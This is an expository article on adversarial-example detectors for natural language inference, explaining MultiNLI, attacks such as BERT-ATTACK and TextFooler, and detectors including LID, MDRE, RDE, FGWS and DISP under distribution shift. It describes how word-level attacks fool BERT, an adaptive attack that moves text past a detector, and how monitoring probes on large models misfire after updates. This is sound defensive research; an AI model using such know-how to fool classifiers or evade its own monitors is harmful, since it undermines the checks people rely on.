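# Distribution shift and the reliability of adversarial-example detectors for natural language inference

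## Inference models, adversarial examples and detectors

An adversarial-example detector is a program that flags inputs to a machine-learning model that someone has probably altered to make the model answer wrongly. Many detectors for text measure how far the model's internal vectors for a new input lie from its vectors for known, unaltered text. A large distance can mean that an attacker tampered with the input, but it can also mean that the input comes from a different kind of source. Researchers call a difference between the data used to build a system and the data it later receives a distribution shift. Natural language inference (NLI) is a convenient task for measuring how much such a shift worsens performance, because its standard test data come in two versions, one from the same sources as the training data and one from other sources.

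### The task and the corpus

In NLI a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open, which is labeled "neutral". The premise "I am a lacto-vegetarian" entails "I do not eat beef" and contradicts "I eat steak every week". It leaves open "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy", since a person may avoid meat for many reasons. The premise and the neutral hypothesis come from the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus (MultiNLI), which Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) introduced in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. One of the four people who checked that neutral pair chose entailment instead.

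The corpus has about 433,000 pairs. Williams and her co-authors drew premises from ten genres of American English and asked crowd workers to write three sentences for each: one definitely correct given the premise, one that might be correct, and one definitely incorrect. For the development and test data, four more workers labelled each pair, and the majority among the five labels became the official one. All five labels agreed for 58.2% of pairs and 1.8% had no majority, so the right answer is somewhat uncertain even before an attacker changes the text.

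The development and test sets each contain 2,000 pairs from each of the ten genres, but the 392,702 training pairs come from only five. Test pairs from those five genres form the matched set, and those from the other five form the mismatched set.

| Test set | Genre | Source of the premises | Mean premise length (words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | Fiction | Novels and stories, 1912–2010 | 14.4 |
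| Matched | Government | Reports, speeches, letters and press releases | 24.4 |
| Matched | Slate | Magazine articles on popular culture | 21.4 |
| Matched | Telephone | Transcribed telephone conversations | 25.9 |
| Matched | Travel | Berlitz travel guides | 24.9 |
| Mismatched | 9/11 | Report of the US commission on the 2001 attacks | 20.6 |
| Mismatched | Face-to-face | Transcribed conversations in person | 18.1 |
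| Mismatched | Letters | Fundraising letters | 20.0 |
| Mismatched | OUP | Oxford University Press books on textiles and child development | 25.7 |
| Mismatched | Verbatim | Short pieces on linguistics for lay readers | 28.3 |

"Mismatched" describes the source of a premise and doesn't imply that the text is strange. A simple model that Williams and colleagues trained only on telephone conversations scored 63% on face-to-face conversations, nearly a point better than on telephone conversations. Their strongest baseline scored 72.3% on the matched set and 72.1% on the mismatched set, though they expected the gap to grow as models fitted the training genres more closely. The hypotheses also differ less across genres than the premises do, because a single pool of crowd workers wrote them all. *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task* (2017), an early competition on the corpus, kept the same split between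 matched and mismatched sources.

### Changing the text and keeping the answer

The victim model is the classifier that an attacker tries to fool. Lei, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Phrase-level Textual Adversarial Attack with Label Preservation*, give a common definition of a successful attack. The victim F classifies a text x correctly, so F(x) = y. The attacker produces a similar text x′ for which F(x′) ≠ y, while a human reader would still answer y. The condition on the human reader is necessary because an edit that changes the correct answer can change the model's answer without fooling it.

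*Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples Based on Distributional Characteristics of Data Representations* (Liu, Dras and Zhang, 2022) gives an example of such a change. The premise attributes higher profit to missing fewer sales. The hypothesis, "Profits declined because less sales were missed", contradicts it. A word-level attack replaced "declined" with "dipped", and the victim model, BERT, a pre-trained language model from 2018, switched its prediction to entailment. A character-level change might misspell "declined" as "decilned", and a phrase-level change might replace it with "went into decline". These last two are illustrations, and it is unknown whether they would fool BERT.

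The character-level attack that Liu and colleagues used swaps neighbouring letters inside a word, drops or adds a letter, or replaces a letter with one next to it on the keyboard. Their word-level attack looks for words that have similar meaning vectors and fit the context, then combines promising replacements over several generations, as in a genetic algorithm. Their phrase-level attack translates sentences into other languages and back. Lei and colleagues use "phrase-level" more narrowly, for an attack in which a parser finds a phrase, the program blanks it out, and a language model fills the gap. Two results for "phrase-level attacks" may therefore concern quite different texts.

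Most word-level attacks are guided searches. In Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, the program first hides each word in turn and records how far the victim's score for the correct label falls:

importance of word w = score(full text) − score(text with w hidden)

It then tries replacements for the most important words, one after another, until the model's answer changes. On matched MultiNLI, this reduced BERT's accuracy from 85.1% to 7.9%, using an average of 19 queries to the victim model and changing 8.8% of the words in the hypothesis. The accuracy figure counts any answer that differs from the original label as an error, which assumes that the label is still correct after the words are replaced.

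### Why the correct label is fragile in inference

The assumption that substituting a word preserves the label is safer for sentiment analysis, where a model decides, for example, whether a film review is favourable. A review has many cues to its verdict, and replacing "story" with "plot" leaves a hostile review hostile. An NLI label describes the relation between two sentences, which can depend entirely on a single word.

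In an example from *NatLogAttack* (Zheng and Zhu, 2023), a premise about two formally dressed, bald older women entails the hypothesis "Two bald women". If "women" is replaced with "matriarchs", the hypothesis still concerns older women, but the premise no longer establishes whether it is true, so the correct label becomes neutral. Zheng and Zhu made this change deliberately to test whether the victim model would change its answer, and it still predicted entailment. An attack that merely substitutes related words can make the same change by accident. If the victim model then predicts neutral, its answer is correct but is counted as a success for the attack.

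An entailed hypothesis stays entailed if a word replacement makes it claim the same or less. For example, a premise that entails "a dog is running" also entails "an animal is running". A contradicted hypothesis stays contradicted if the new version claims the same or more. A premise that rules out "a dog is running" also rules out "a poodle is running", but perhaps not "an animal is running". Negation reverses the effect of a replacement, so "no poodle barked" claims less than "no dog barked". Zheng and Zhu built their attack on rules of this kind. Their rule for neutral pairs requires an equivalent or stronger hypothesis, which seems to allow some replacements that change the label. The premise "Ann owns no poodle" is neutral toward "Ann owns a dog" but contradicts the stronger "Ann owns a poodle".

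Human judgements support the difference between the tasks. Li and colleagues mixed original and altered texts, asked three annotators to label them, and took the majority label. After the attack, the annotators' accuracy fell from 0.91 to 0.85 on film reviews from the IMDB dataset and from 0.90 to 0.70 on MultiNLI. The average semantic rating fell by only 0.2 points in both cases, so a general score for preserved meaning did not reflect most of the problems with the inference labels. The samples were small, with 100 original and 100 altered texts per task, but the gap between the tasks is wide.

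Zheng and Zhu used a stricter rule, counting an attack as successful only if the victim model erred and most annotators confirmed the intended label. Under that rule, no label-preserving attack on BERT had a success rate above 39.7% on MultiNLI. CLARE, which replaces, inserts and merges words, reached 25.2%. Lei and colleagues had reported 86.2% for CLARE on MultiNLI without human validation. The experiments differ in which sentences they altered, so validation may not explain the entire gap.

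For *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) ran the same attacks on several tasks and discarded examples that failed automatic or human checks. For TextFooler, which swaps words with similar vectors, they discarded 97.6% of successful attacks on MultiNLI and 90.6% on the sentiment task. For TextBugger, which introduces typos, the rate was lower on MultiNLI (87.1%) than on sentiment (90.0%). We would expect this pattern if the problem in NLI is that attacks change the meaning, since typos rarely do. The absolute figures need care, however. According to the paper's abstract, about 90% of generated examples change the meaning or mislead annotators, but the paper's own breakdown shows that automatic filters removed 60–80% of the examples because they failed to fool other models or changed too many words.

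Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is in general. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022) says that a synonym can change the meaning, but cites human evaluations, including one in *BERT-ATTACK*, in which the meaning and label usually stayed the same. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) found that four common methods propose many words that are ungrammatical or change the meaning. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) tightened two attacks' similarity requirements to match human judgement and required better grammar, and success rates fell by more than 70 percentage points. For NLI, evidence from the task itself should count for more than an average over tasks, and it suggests that at least a substantial minority of labels are wrong.

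This problem also affects how detectors are tested. If an "adversarial" pair's correct label has changed, flagging the pair counts as a success even when the victim model answered correctly. Some altered texts are also easy to spot for reasons that have little to do with fooling a model. For example, one MultiNLI attack printed by Liu and colleagues changed "store" to "shopping", producing the ungrammatical "It's possible to shopping words in a temporary dictionary".

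### What a detector does

A detector computes a score s(x) for each input and flags the input if the score reaches a threshold t. The system can then refuse to answer or pass the case to a person. Detection leaves the victim model unchanged, whereas the goal of robustness is a victim that also answers correctly on the altered text. A common method for improving robustness is adversarial training, which adds altered examples with their correct labels to the training data. Liu and colleagues call detection reactive defence and robustness proactive defence.

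*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that detection is, in one important sense, no easier than classification, even though a detector does not have to give the right answer. The detector in the proof is a classifier that may also reject an input. It must classify the original input correctly, and for every alteration within a distance ε it must either reject or answer correctly. Any such detector can be used to build an ordinary classifier that withstands alterations up to ε/2. When the detector rejects an input, the new classifier searches within ε/2 of that input for one that the detector accepts, and copies that answer. The search will succeed because the original text lies within that radius, and the copied answer is correct because everything within the radius is at most ε from the original.

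The search may be too slow to give a practical way of building a better classifier. Tramèr instead used the theorem to check whether the claims made for 14 published detectors were plausible, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known. The proof concerns the worst possible alteration, whereas detectors for NLI are usually tested under easier conditions. Liu and colleagues, for instance, generated attacks against BERT alone and did not try to evade the detector. Good results under those conditions do not conflict with the theorem, but they are weak evidence of how a detector would perform against an attacker who knows it is there.

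### Counting a detector's errors

A benign input is one that nobody has altered in order to fool the victim, however odd or badly spelled it may be. Suppose a detector examines 100 adversarial and 100 benign inputs, with these invented results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Benign | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector flags, here 80%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign inputs that it flags, here 10%. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct, here (80 + 90)/200 = 85%. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are adversarial, here 80/90 or about 89%.

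Accuracy and precision depend on the mix of inputs. Liu and colleagues tested on equal numbers of originals and altered versions, where guessing yields 50% accuracy. Adversarial inputs may be much rarer in deployment. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are adversarial, the same detector catches 80 of them and raises 990 false alarms, so its precision drops to about 7.5%. If benign text from a new source then doubles the FPR to 20%, accuracy on the balanced set falls only from 85% to 80%, but false alarms in the larger stream rise from 990 to 1,980. Accuracy alone does not determine the FPR, since a TPR of 75% with an FPR of 5% also yields 85% accuracy on the balanced set.

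AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, evaluates a detector without requiring a threshold. It is the probability that a random adversarial input scores higher than a random benign one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Because AUROC measures only ranking, it stays the same if a new genre raises every score by the same amount, even though a fixed threshold would then flag more benign text.

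### One collection for learning, another for use

A detector is trained on ordinary text from one collection but then has to classify text from another. One trained on government reports and travel guides may be given fundraising letters, with no training examples to show that such letters are harmless. Liu and colleagues reported lower accuracy on MultiNLI than on film reviews, and called this unsurprising because they had used the mismatched test set. Their explanation is reasonable, but the two datasets also differ in task and text length, and any of these differences could have lowered accuracy.

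The detectors built around BERT are now historical systems, and few people would choose one to protect a current model. Reliability under distribution shift is still a concern for newer detectors. Developers now monitor large language models with probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) found that a high AUROC can coexist with poor detection at a fixed threshold. A probe's inputs can also shift when the text stays the same but the model changes. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that harmless model updates changed the false positive rate at a fixed threshold while AUROC barely changed.

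## Detectors that measure distance in representation space

Before a language model gives an answer, it turns the text into vectors, which are lists of numbers. Each of BERT's 12 layers produces a vector of 768 numbers for every token (a word or a piece of a word). Texts that the model treats alike tend to have vectors that lie close together, so a detector can use distance as its score. The detector measures distance from a reference set of benign examples, which usually come from the victim model's training data.

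### The shared assumption

Detectors of this kind rely on an argument with two premises:

1. Benign inputs lie near the reference set in representation space.
2. An attack moves an input away from the reference set.
3. Therefore, an input far from the reference set is probably adversarial.

Most of the research concerns the second premise. Ordinary images or texts occupy only a small part of the space of possible vectors, and researchers often picture that part as a thin curved surface, or submanifold. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) summarises earlier work on images as showing that adversarial examples lie in low-probability regions, off this surface but close to it. Liu and colleagues applied the idea to text. They assume that examples with the same predicted label share a submanifold, and that an attack moves an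 example from its own submanifold to another, where it is out of place. But they point out that an attacker edits words and has no direct control over the vectors, so the altered text may not end up unusually far away.

The assumption that adversarial examples lie far from ordinary ones in representation space has known exceptions. *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces* (Lu, Chen and Yu, 2018) found that local intrinsic dimensionality, a distance-based score, was ineffective for adversarial images built against a different model. *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Yoo, Jang and colleagues, 2022) tested an attacker who knows how the detector works and keeps changing words until the victim model is more than 90% confident in the wrong answer. The altered text then lies closer to ordinary examples of the wrong class.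 For BERT on film reviews, this attack reduced the detector's AUROC from 0.977 to 0.947.

The first premise is the weaker one for text from a new source. If benign inputs such as the fundraising letters mentioned earlier also lie far away, the conclusion fails, even if every attack moves its input as the second premise requires.

Some of these methods were not designed to distinguish attacks from unfamiliar inputs. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proposed a single distance score for image models to detect both. In two of the paper's tests, the score caught 95.8% of the images from a strong attack and 90.9% of the images from an unfamiliar collection, each time while accepting 95% of ordinary images. Such a score is useful for a system that should refuse anything unusual, but a high score could mean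 either an attack or an unfamiliar input. Yoo and colleagues similarly call the inputs that their detector flags "novel (adversarial) samples".

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from a point. If points lie evenly along a line, doubling the radius around one of them doubles the number of neighbours inside. On a flat sheet the number grows fourfold, and in a solid block eightfold. The dimension m is the exponent in this relation between volume V and radius r:

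V₂/V₁ = (r₂/r₁)^m, so m = ln(V₂/V₁) / ln(r₂/r₁)

LID replaces volume with probability. Let F(r) be the probability that a random example from the data lies within distance r of the input x. Ma and colleagues apply the formula for m to a tiny increase in radius, from r to (1+ε)r, with F in place of V. As ε shrinks to zero, the result becomes

LID_F(r) = r·F′(r) / F(r)

where F′(r) is the rate at which F grows with r. The LID at x is the limit of this quantity as r shrinks to zero. If F(r) is proportional to r^m, the formula returns m, as it should. For real data the result need not be a whole number.

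Nobody knows F for real text, so a program estimates LID from the distances to the k nearest examples in the reference set:

LID(x) = −[(1/k) Σ log(r_i/r_k)]⁻¹

Here r_i is the distance to the i-th nearest neighbour, r_k is the distance to the farthest of the k neighbours, the sum runs from i = 1 to k, and the logarithm is natural. Suppose k = 4 and the distances are 1, 2, 3 and 4. The ratios are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, their logarithms average −0.592, and the LID is 1/0.592, or about 1.7. If the distances are 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4, the ratios are close to 1, their logarithms average −0.080, and the LID is about 12.5. So LID is high when the neighbours are at nearly the same distance from x.

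Ma and colleagues expected high values for attacks for a geometric reason. An ordinary image and its neighbours lie on the same surface, which has fairly low dimension. An attacker who can adjust every pixel can push the image off that surface in a great many directions. Its nearest neighbours then probably come from several surfaces, which together span more dimensions than any one of them. This reasoning is less convincing for text, where an attacker may change only one word and has far fewer directions to choose from.

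To turn LID into a detector for text, Liu and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. They run the text through the BERT victim model and take the vector for the first token at each of the 12 layers. This token is a marker that BERT puts before the text, and the classifier bases its answer on the marker's vector from the last layer.
2. At each layer they find the k nearest reference vectors and estimate the LID, which gives 12 numbers per text.
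3. They feed the 12 numbers to a logistic regression, which multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability that the text is adversarial.

The logistic regression learns its weights from a fitting set of examples labelled as benign or adversarial. Liu and colleagues tried values of k from 10 to 40, as well as 100 and 1,000. The general claim that attacks raise LID motivated the method, but the fitted detector can use any pattern across the layers that separates the two groups. A layer's weight can be negative, in which case a high LID at that layer counts as evidence that a text is benign.

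The original image detector worked in much the same way, except that Ma and colleagues fitted it on images with random noise as well as normal and adversarial images. They labelled the noisy images as non-adversarial, because a detector should not treat harmless noise as an attack. Liu and colleagues fitted their text detector only on original texts and their altered versions. The image detector reached an AUROC of 0.989 against the strongest attack tested on a standard image collection, compared with 0.938 for a detector that combined two earlier measures. The text detector averaged about 77% accuracy over film reviews and NLI, while Liu and colleagues cite accuracies mostly near or above 90% for LID on images.

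Researchers now use related measures on prompts to large language models. *CurvaLID* (Yung, Huang and colleagues, 2025) combines LID with a measure of how sharply the meaning changes from word to word, and it detected about 99% of adversarial prompts. It estimates LID from the mean neighbour distance and the distance to the k-th neighbour. The vectors come from a small network trained to recognise which of several benign datasets a prompt belongs to, so the choice of those datasets shapes the representation.

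Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, study a different point cloud, formed by the tokens within a single prompt. Shuffling the tokens raises the cloud's intrinsic dimension. A simple classifier can also use the intrinsic dimension at each layer to separate malicious prompts from benign ones.

### Nearest neighbours in four models

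The MultiDistance Representation Ensemble (MDRE), which Liu and colleagues introduced alongside their version of LID, uses plain distance. It draws on BERT and three other pre-trained language models, RoBERTa, XLNet and BART. For each new text it works in five steps:

1. The victim model predicts a label for the text, for example "entailment".
2. MDRE selects the training examples for which the victim model predicts the same label.
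3. It computes BERT vectors for the text and these examples, and finds the example with the smallest Euclidean distance to the text. This is the ordinary straight-line distance, √Σ(u_j − v_j)² for vectors u and v.
4. It repeats the search with vectors from RoBERTa, XLNet and BART. The nearest example may be a different one each time.
5. A logistic regression turns the four distances into a probability that the text is adversarial.

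The restriction to one label follows from the assumption about submanifolds. In the earlier example, replacing "declined" with "dipped" changed BERT's prediction from contradiction to entailment. MDRE would compare the altered pair with training pairs that BERT also labels as entailment, and the altered pair should be far from them because its sentences still contradict each other. If BERT misclassifies a benign pair, MDRE may also compare that pair with unsuitable training pairs.

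The four models are meant to offset one another's errors, because no model's vectors capture meaning perfectly. Liu and colleagues also tested each model alone on film reviews, where the benefit of combining them was modest. The full ensemble's accuracy was higher than the best single model's by 2.4 percentage points for character-level attacks, 1.8 for phrase-level attacks and 0.2 for word-level attacks.

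### What a change of scale does

LID and MDRE both use distances to neighbours, but they can respond differently to the same change in those distances. Suppose text from a new genre lies twice as far from every reference example as familiar text does. The ratios in the LID formula stay the same, because (2r_i)/(2r_k) = r_i/r_k. If the distances double at every layer, all 12 LID values are unchanged, and so is the LID detector's output. Every input to MDRE, however, doubles if the distances double in all four models.

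An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose MDRE's logistic regression adds the four distances, multiplies the sum by 0.5 and subtracts 6. A benign text with distances 2, 2, 3 and 3 then gets a score of −1, which corresponds to a 27% probability of being adversarial. If all four distances double, the score rises to 4 and the probability to 98%. A fitted model could behave differently, since the four distances are likely to be correlated and some weights may be negative.

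A real change of genre will rarely multiply all distances by the same factor. The new text might instead lie well outside a cluster of reference examples. Its distances to the members of the cluster would then be nearly equal, which produces a high LID. The table below shows this case by adding 10 to each distance in the first row.

| Distances to the four nearest neighbours | Nearest distance | LID |
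|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 1.7 |
| 2, 4, 6, 8 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 11, 12, 13, 14 | 11 | 8.5 |
| 3.4, 3.6, 3.8, 4 | 3.4 | 12.5 |
| 0.34, 0.36, 0.38, 0.40 | 0.34 | 12.5 |

LID is therefore insensitive to scale but can still respond to a new genre. *Dimensionality-Aware Outlier Detection* (Anderberg, Bailey and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that outliers of any kind tend to have high LID. If the reference examples around a new genre are merely sparser, MDRE's inputs will grow while LID may hardly change. If the genre lies apart from the reference set, both may rise. Knowing that a genre is new is not enough to predict which will happen, and a test of one detector is poor evidence about the other.

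The LID estimate rises with each ratio r_i/r_k, so if r_k is held fixed, moving the other neighbours closer to x lowers the LID. Liu and colleagues write that the estimate is smaller when the neighbours are "compact" and bigger otherwise. This is correct if "compact" refers to the ratios, but wrong if it means that the neighbours are near x, or near one another. The last row of the table is by far the most compact in that second sense, with all four neighbours within 0.40 of the input, yet it ties for the highest LID. The second row is much more spread out and has the lowest.

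Ma and colleagues chose LID partly because it differs from measures of closeness. In their example, a normal and an adversarial point each have 50 neighbours within the same radius, at the same mean distance of 0.19, but the estimated LID is about 1.5 for the normal point and 4.4 for the adversarial one. *SupLID* (2025), which applies LID to image segmentation, also notes that LID uses the same information as many distance-based detectors but adapts to local differences in dimension.

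### Mahalanobis distance and robust density estimation

Nearest-neighbour methods compare an input with individual examples. Another approach summarises each class by the centre and shape of its cloud of vectors. Let z be the vector for input x, μ_c the mean vector of the training examples in class c, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much the vectors vary in each direction around their class means. The squared Mahalanobis distance to the closest class is

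M(x) = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Lee and colleagues use −M(x) as a measure of confidence, so a large M(x) marks an input as suspicious. The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which ordinary data vary more. For example, if two independent directions have variances of 4 and 0.25, an input 2 units from the mean along the first has a squared distance of 2²/4 = 1, while an input 2 units from the mean along the second has a squared distance of 2²/0.25 = 16. The two inputs are equally far from the mean in Euclidean distance, but the second is much more unusual. Lee and colleagues compute the score at several layers and add the scores with weights from a logistic regression.

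This score also depends on scale. The reference set fixes the mean and covariance, so if z moves twice as far from the class mean in the same direction, its squared distance to that mean quadruples. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found a related weakness in several image models, where images with longer vectors tended to have larger Mahalanobis distances whether or not they came from an unfamiliar source. Artificially lengthening the vectors of unfamiliar images made them easier to detect, and shortening them made them harder. They propose dividing every vector by its length before computing the means, covariance and distances, which consistently improved detection across 44 image models. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) covers both versions of the score.

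Robust density estimation (RDE), the method of Yoo and colleagues, adapts this approach to text:

1. It takes the victim model's last-layer vector for each of a sample of training texts (8,000 in their experiments).
2. It reduces each vector from 768 numbers to 100 with kernel principal component analysis. The ordinary form of this analysis keeps the directions in which the data vary most, and the kernel form can also follow curved patterns.
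3. For each class, it estimates a mean and a covariance from the most tightly packed subset of the data, ignoring outliers. The name for this technique is the Minimum Covariance Determinant.
4. It reduces the vector of a new text in the same way and computes its likelihood under a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution for the class that the victim model predicts. A low likelihood marks the text as adversarial.

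With z now the reduced vector and ŷ the predicted class, the negative log-likelihood serves as the detector's score:

s(x) = ½(z − μ_ŷ)ᵀ Σ_ŷ⁻¹ (z − μ_ŷ) + ½ log det Σ_ŷ + constant

The first term is half the squared Mahalanobis distance. Unlike Lee and colleagues' score, RDE has a separate covariance for each class and uses the predicted class, which may not be the closest one.

Step 2 addresses a numerical problem. In the full 768 dimensions, some directions had a variance of around 10⁻¹². Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ divides by these variances, so Yoo and colleagues calculate that an error of 10⁻³ in the estimated mean could grow to as much as 10⁹. Step 3 prevents a few odd training texts from shifting the mean or inflating the covariance. By default, it keeps only slightly more than half of the examples. RDE therefore models normal text on the more typical half of each class, which may be a strict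 standard for benign but unusual text.

The two steps considerably improved detection of TextFooler attacks. With the FPR fixed at 10%, RDE had a TPR of 96.6% for BERT on long film reviews, compared with 86.3% for a plain Gaussian fit. On single-sentence reviews, RDE raised the TPR from 33.3% to 66.1% but still missed about a third of the attacks. RDE had the highest AUROC in 29 of 30 combinations of dataset, attack and model. The datasets covered sentiment and news topics, so the results do not show how well RDE would work on inference.

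RDE also has a practical advantage over LID and MDRE, because it can be fitted without adversarial examples. It still assumes that benign text resembles the reference set. A change of scale affects RDE less simply than it affects the Mahalanobis score, because the kernel in step 2 measures similarity as exp(−γ‖u − v‖²), where γ is a positive constant. This value is close to zero for any text far from all the reference examples, so very distant texts end up at nearly the same point after the reduction, and doubling their distance has little further effect.

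Colombo, Picot and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors*, object to the Gaussian assumption and to the need to estimate and invert a covariance matrix in many dimensions. Their detector repeatedly cuts the space in two at random and measures the share of reference vectors on the same side as the input. The average share is high for a text deep inside the cloud of its predicted class and low for one at the edge. The method avoids both problems but still relies on benign inputs lying inside the cloud.

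### Detectors that work on words

Two other methods, which Liu and colleagues used for comparison, change the text and measure the victim model's response. The first is frequency-guided word substitutions (FGWS). In *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) observed that word-level attacks tend to replace common words with rarer ones. For one attack on film reviews, the original words had a mean log frequency equivalent to about 665 occurrences in the training data, compared with about 40 for their replacements.

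FGWS reverses the process. It selects every word whose frequency in the training data is below a threshold δ, looks up words with similar meanings, and substitutes the most frequent of them if it is more common than the original. If X is the text received, X′ the text after substitution and y the victim model's prediction for X, FGWS flags X when

f(X)_y − f(X′)_y > γ

where f(X)_y is the victim model's confidence in label y. Mozes and colleagues chose γ so that FGWS would flag at most 10% of the unaltered texts in a validation set. In one of their examples, the victim model was 99.9% confident that "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" was positive. An attack changed "smart" to "impertinent" and "sweet" to "odoriferous", after which the model predicted negative with 56.3% confidence. FGWS restored both words, and the confidence in "negative" fell to 0.1%.

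FGWS is weaker when the replacements are not especially rare. In the experiments by Yoo and colleagues on film reviews with BERT, it caught 88.2% of one synonym attack, about the same as RDE's 87.8%. Against an attack that uses BERT to propose replacements, it caught 62.1%, while RDE caught 93.8%. Liu and colleagues point out that an attacker's word can be rarer than the word it replaced and still be common. In their list, the replacement "regarded" is nearly as frequent in English as "runner", one of the original words, so no single frequency threshold would separate replacements from originals well.

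*Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) introduces the second method, DISP. A BERT model trained on examples of character-level and word-level attacks first classifies each token as altered or unaltered. A second model hides each token flagged as altered and uses the two tokens on either side to predict a vector for the missing word. DISP then inserts the word whose vector is nearest to the prediction. On single-sentence reviews, DISP detected inserted letters with an F1 score (which combines precision and TPR) of 0.93, but scored only 0.51 on words replaced by others with similar meanings.

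DISP's repairs can be rough. Given the altered comedy review, it changed "impertinent" to "little", left "odoriferous" alone and replaced "a", which the attack had not changed, with "the". The victim model still returned to a positive prediction, with 79.3% confidence. This counts as a success for DISP because Zhou and colleagues designed it to recover correct answers, not to label whole texts as adversarial.

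To score DISP as a detector, Liu and colleagues counted a benign text as correctly handled if the repair left the prediction unchanged, and an adversarial text if the repair restored the prediction for the original text. A deployed system has no access to the original, so it could only check whether the repair changes the prediction. The two rules are equivalent with two labels, but not with the three labels of NLI. If the original prediction was contradiction and the repair changes the prediction from entailment to neutral, a deployed system would flag the pair, but Liu and colleagues would count it as a miss. Their rule may therefore understate how many attacks DISP could flag on NLI.

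FGWS works on words, but it still depends on training data because it counts word frequencies in the training corpus. The technical terms of a new genre may therefore fall below its threshold. Replacing them with common words would seldom change the answer in sentiment analysis, but it can in NLI. If the premise is "The shirt is made of cotton", the hypothesis "The shirt is made of calico" is neutral, because calico is only one kind of cotton cloth. If FGWS replaces "calico" with "cotton", the premise entails the hypothesis. A victim model that answers both versions correctly would lose confidence in "neutral", so FGWS would flag a benign pair.

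## Which distribution has changed, and what that does to error rates

FGWS would flag the calico pair because the victim model's training corpus contains few mentions of calico. Most detectors depend on more than one dataset, and "trained on matched data" doesn't specify which of them match. A detector's developers may have used many fundraising letters for one purpose and none for another, and the resulting errors depend on which purpose lacked them.

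### Five collections of examples

The victim classifier learns its task from its training set, which therefore affects the vectors it produces. The reference set supplies the neighbours or class means used to measure distance. A supervised detector learns to separate attacks from benign inputs on the fitting set. Researchers set the threshold on the calibration set, which contains only benign examples, and count errors on the test set. In deployment, incoming text replaces the test set.

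Few detectors use all five. RDE needs no fitting set, and the text versions of LID and MDRE have no separate calibration set because the logistic regression learns its cut-off from the fitting set. The table gives the most direct consequence of a difference between each pair.

| Collections that differ | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Victim's training set and reference set | The detector's standard of normal text comes from text that the victim handles less reliably |
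| Victim's training set and fitting set | The victim may be easier to fool on the fitting texts, so the detector learns from unusually slight attacks |
| Victim's training set and calibration set | The victim's extra mistakes distort the benign scores that fix the threshold |
| Victim's training set and test set | The victim errs more on benign text, and detectors that use its predicted label compare that text with the wrong class |
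| Reference set and fitting set | The detector learns to treat large distances as normal, and may miss attacks on text closer to the reference set |
| Reference set and calibration set | Large benign distances push the threshold up, so attacks on familiar text slip under it |
| Reference set and test set | Benign text may lie far from every reference example and look like an attack |
| Fitting set and calibration set | The threshold suits the calibration text, but the weights do not, so the detector may catch fewer attacks at the chosen FPR |
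| Fitting set and test set | The weights suit other texts or other attacks, so the ranking can worsen or even reverse |
| Calibration set and test set | The FPR departs from the chosen value, even if the ranking is as good as before |

If only the test set changes, four of these pairs come apart together, and a single accuracy figure cannot separate their effects.

A detector can also fail if its benign fitting examples are in the reference set. Each example is then its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero, and the detector learns to treat any other distance as a sign of an attack. Ma and colleagues avoid this by leaving the input out of its own reference sample. They estimate LID from as few as 100 benign training images, which they assume come from the same distribution as the input. If that assumption is wrong, the formula still returns an estimate, but it no longer describes the data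 around an ordinary input.

The harm to the victim model varies widely, even among sources that all count as "mismatched". For *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) built new test sets for a question-answering task, following the original procedure closely but taking the passages from different sources. Across more than 100 models, the average score for overlap with the correct answer fell by 3.8 points on newspaper articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews. Human scores fell by at most 3.0 points.

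Miller and colleagues also divide the difference between two test results into three parts. The adaptivity gap arises when researchers have tuned a model to the old test set, the generalization gap comes from random variation in drawing a finite new sample, and the distribution gap comes from the change of source. Only the distribution gap is an effect of mismatch. The same division applies to a detector if someone chose its settings, such as the number of neighbours, by looking at test results.

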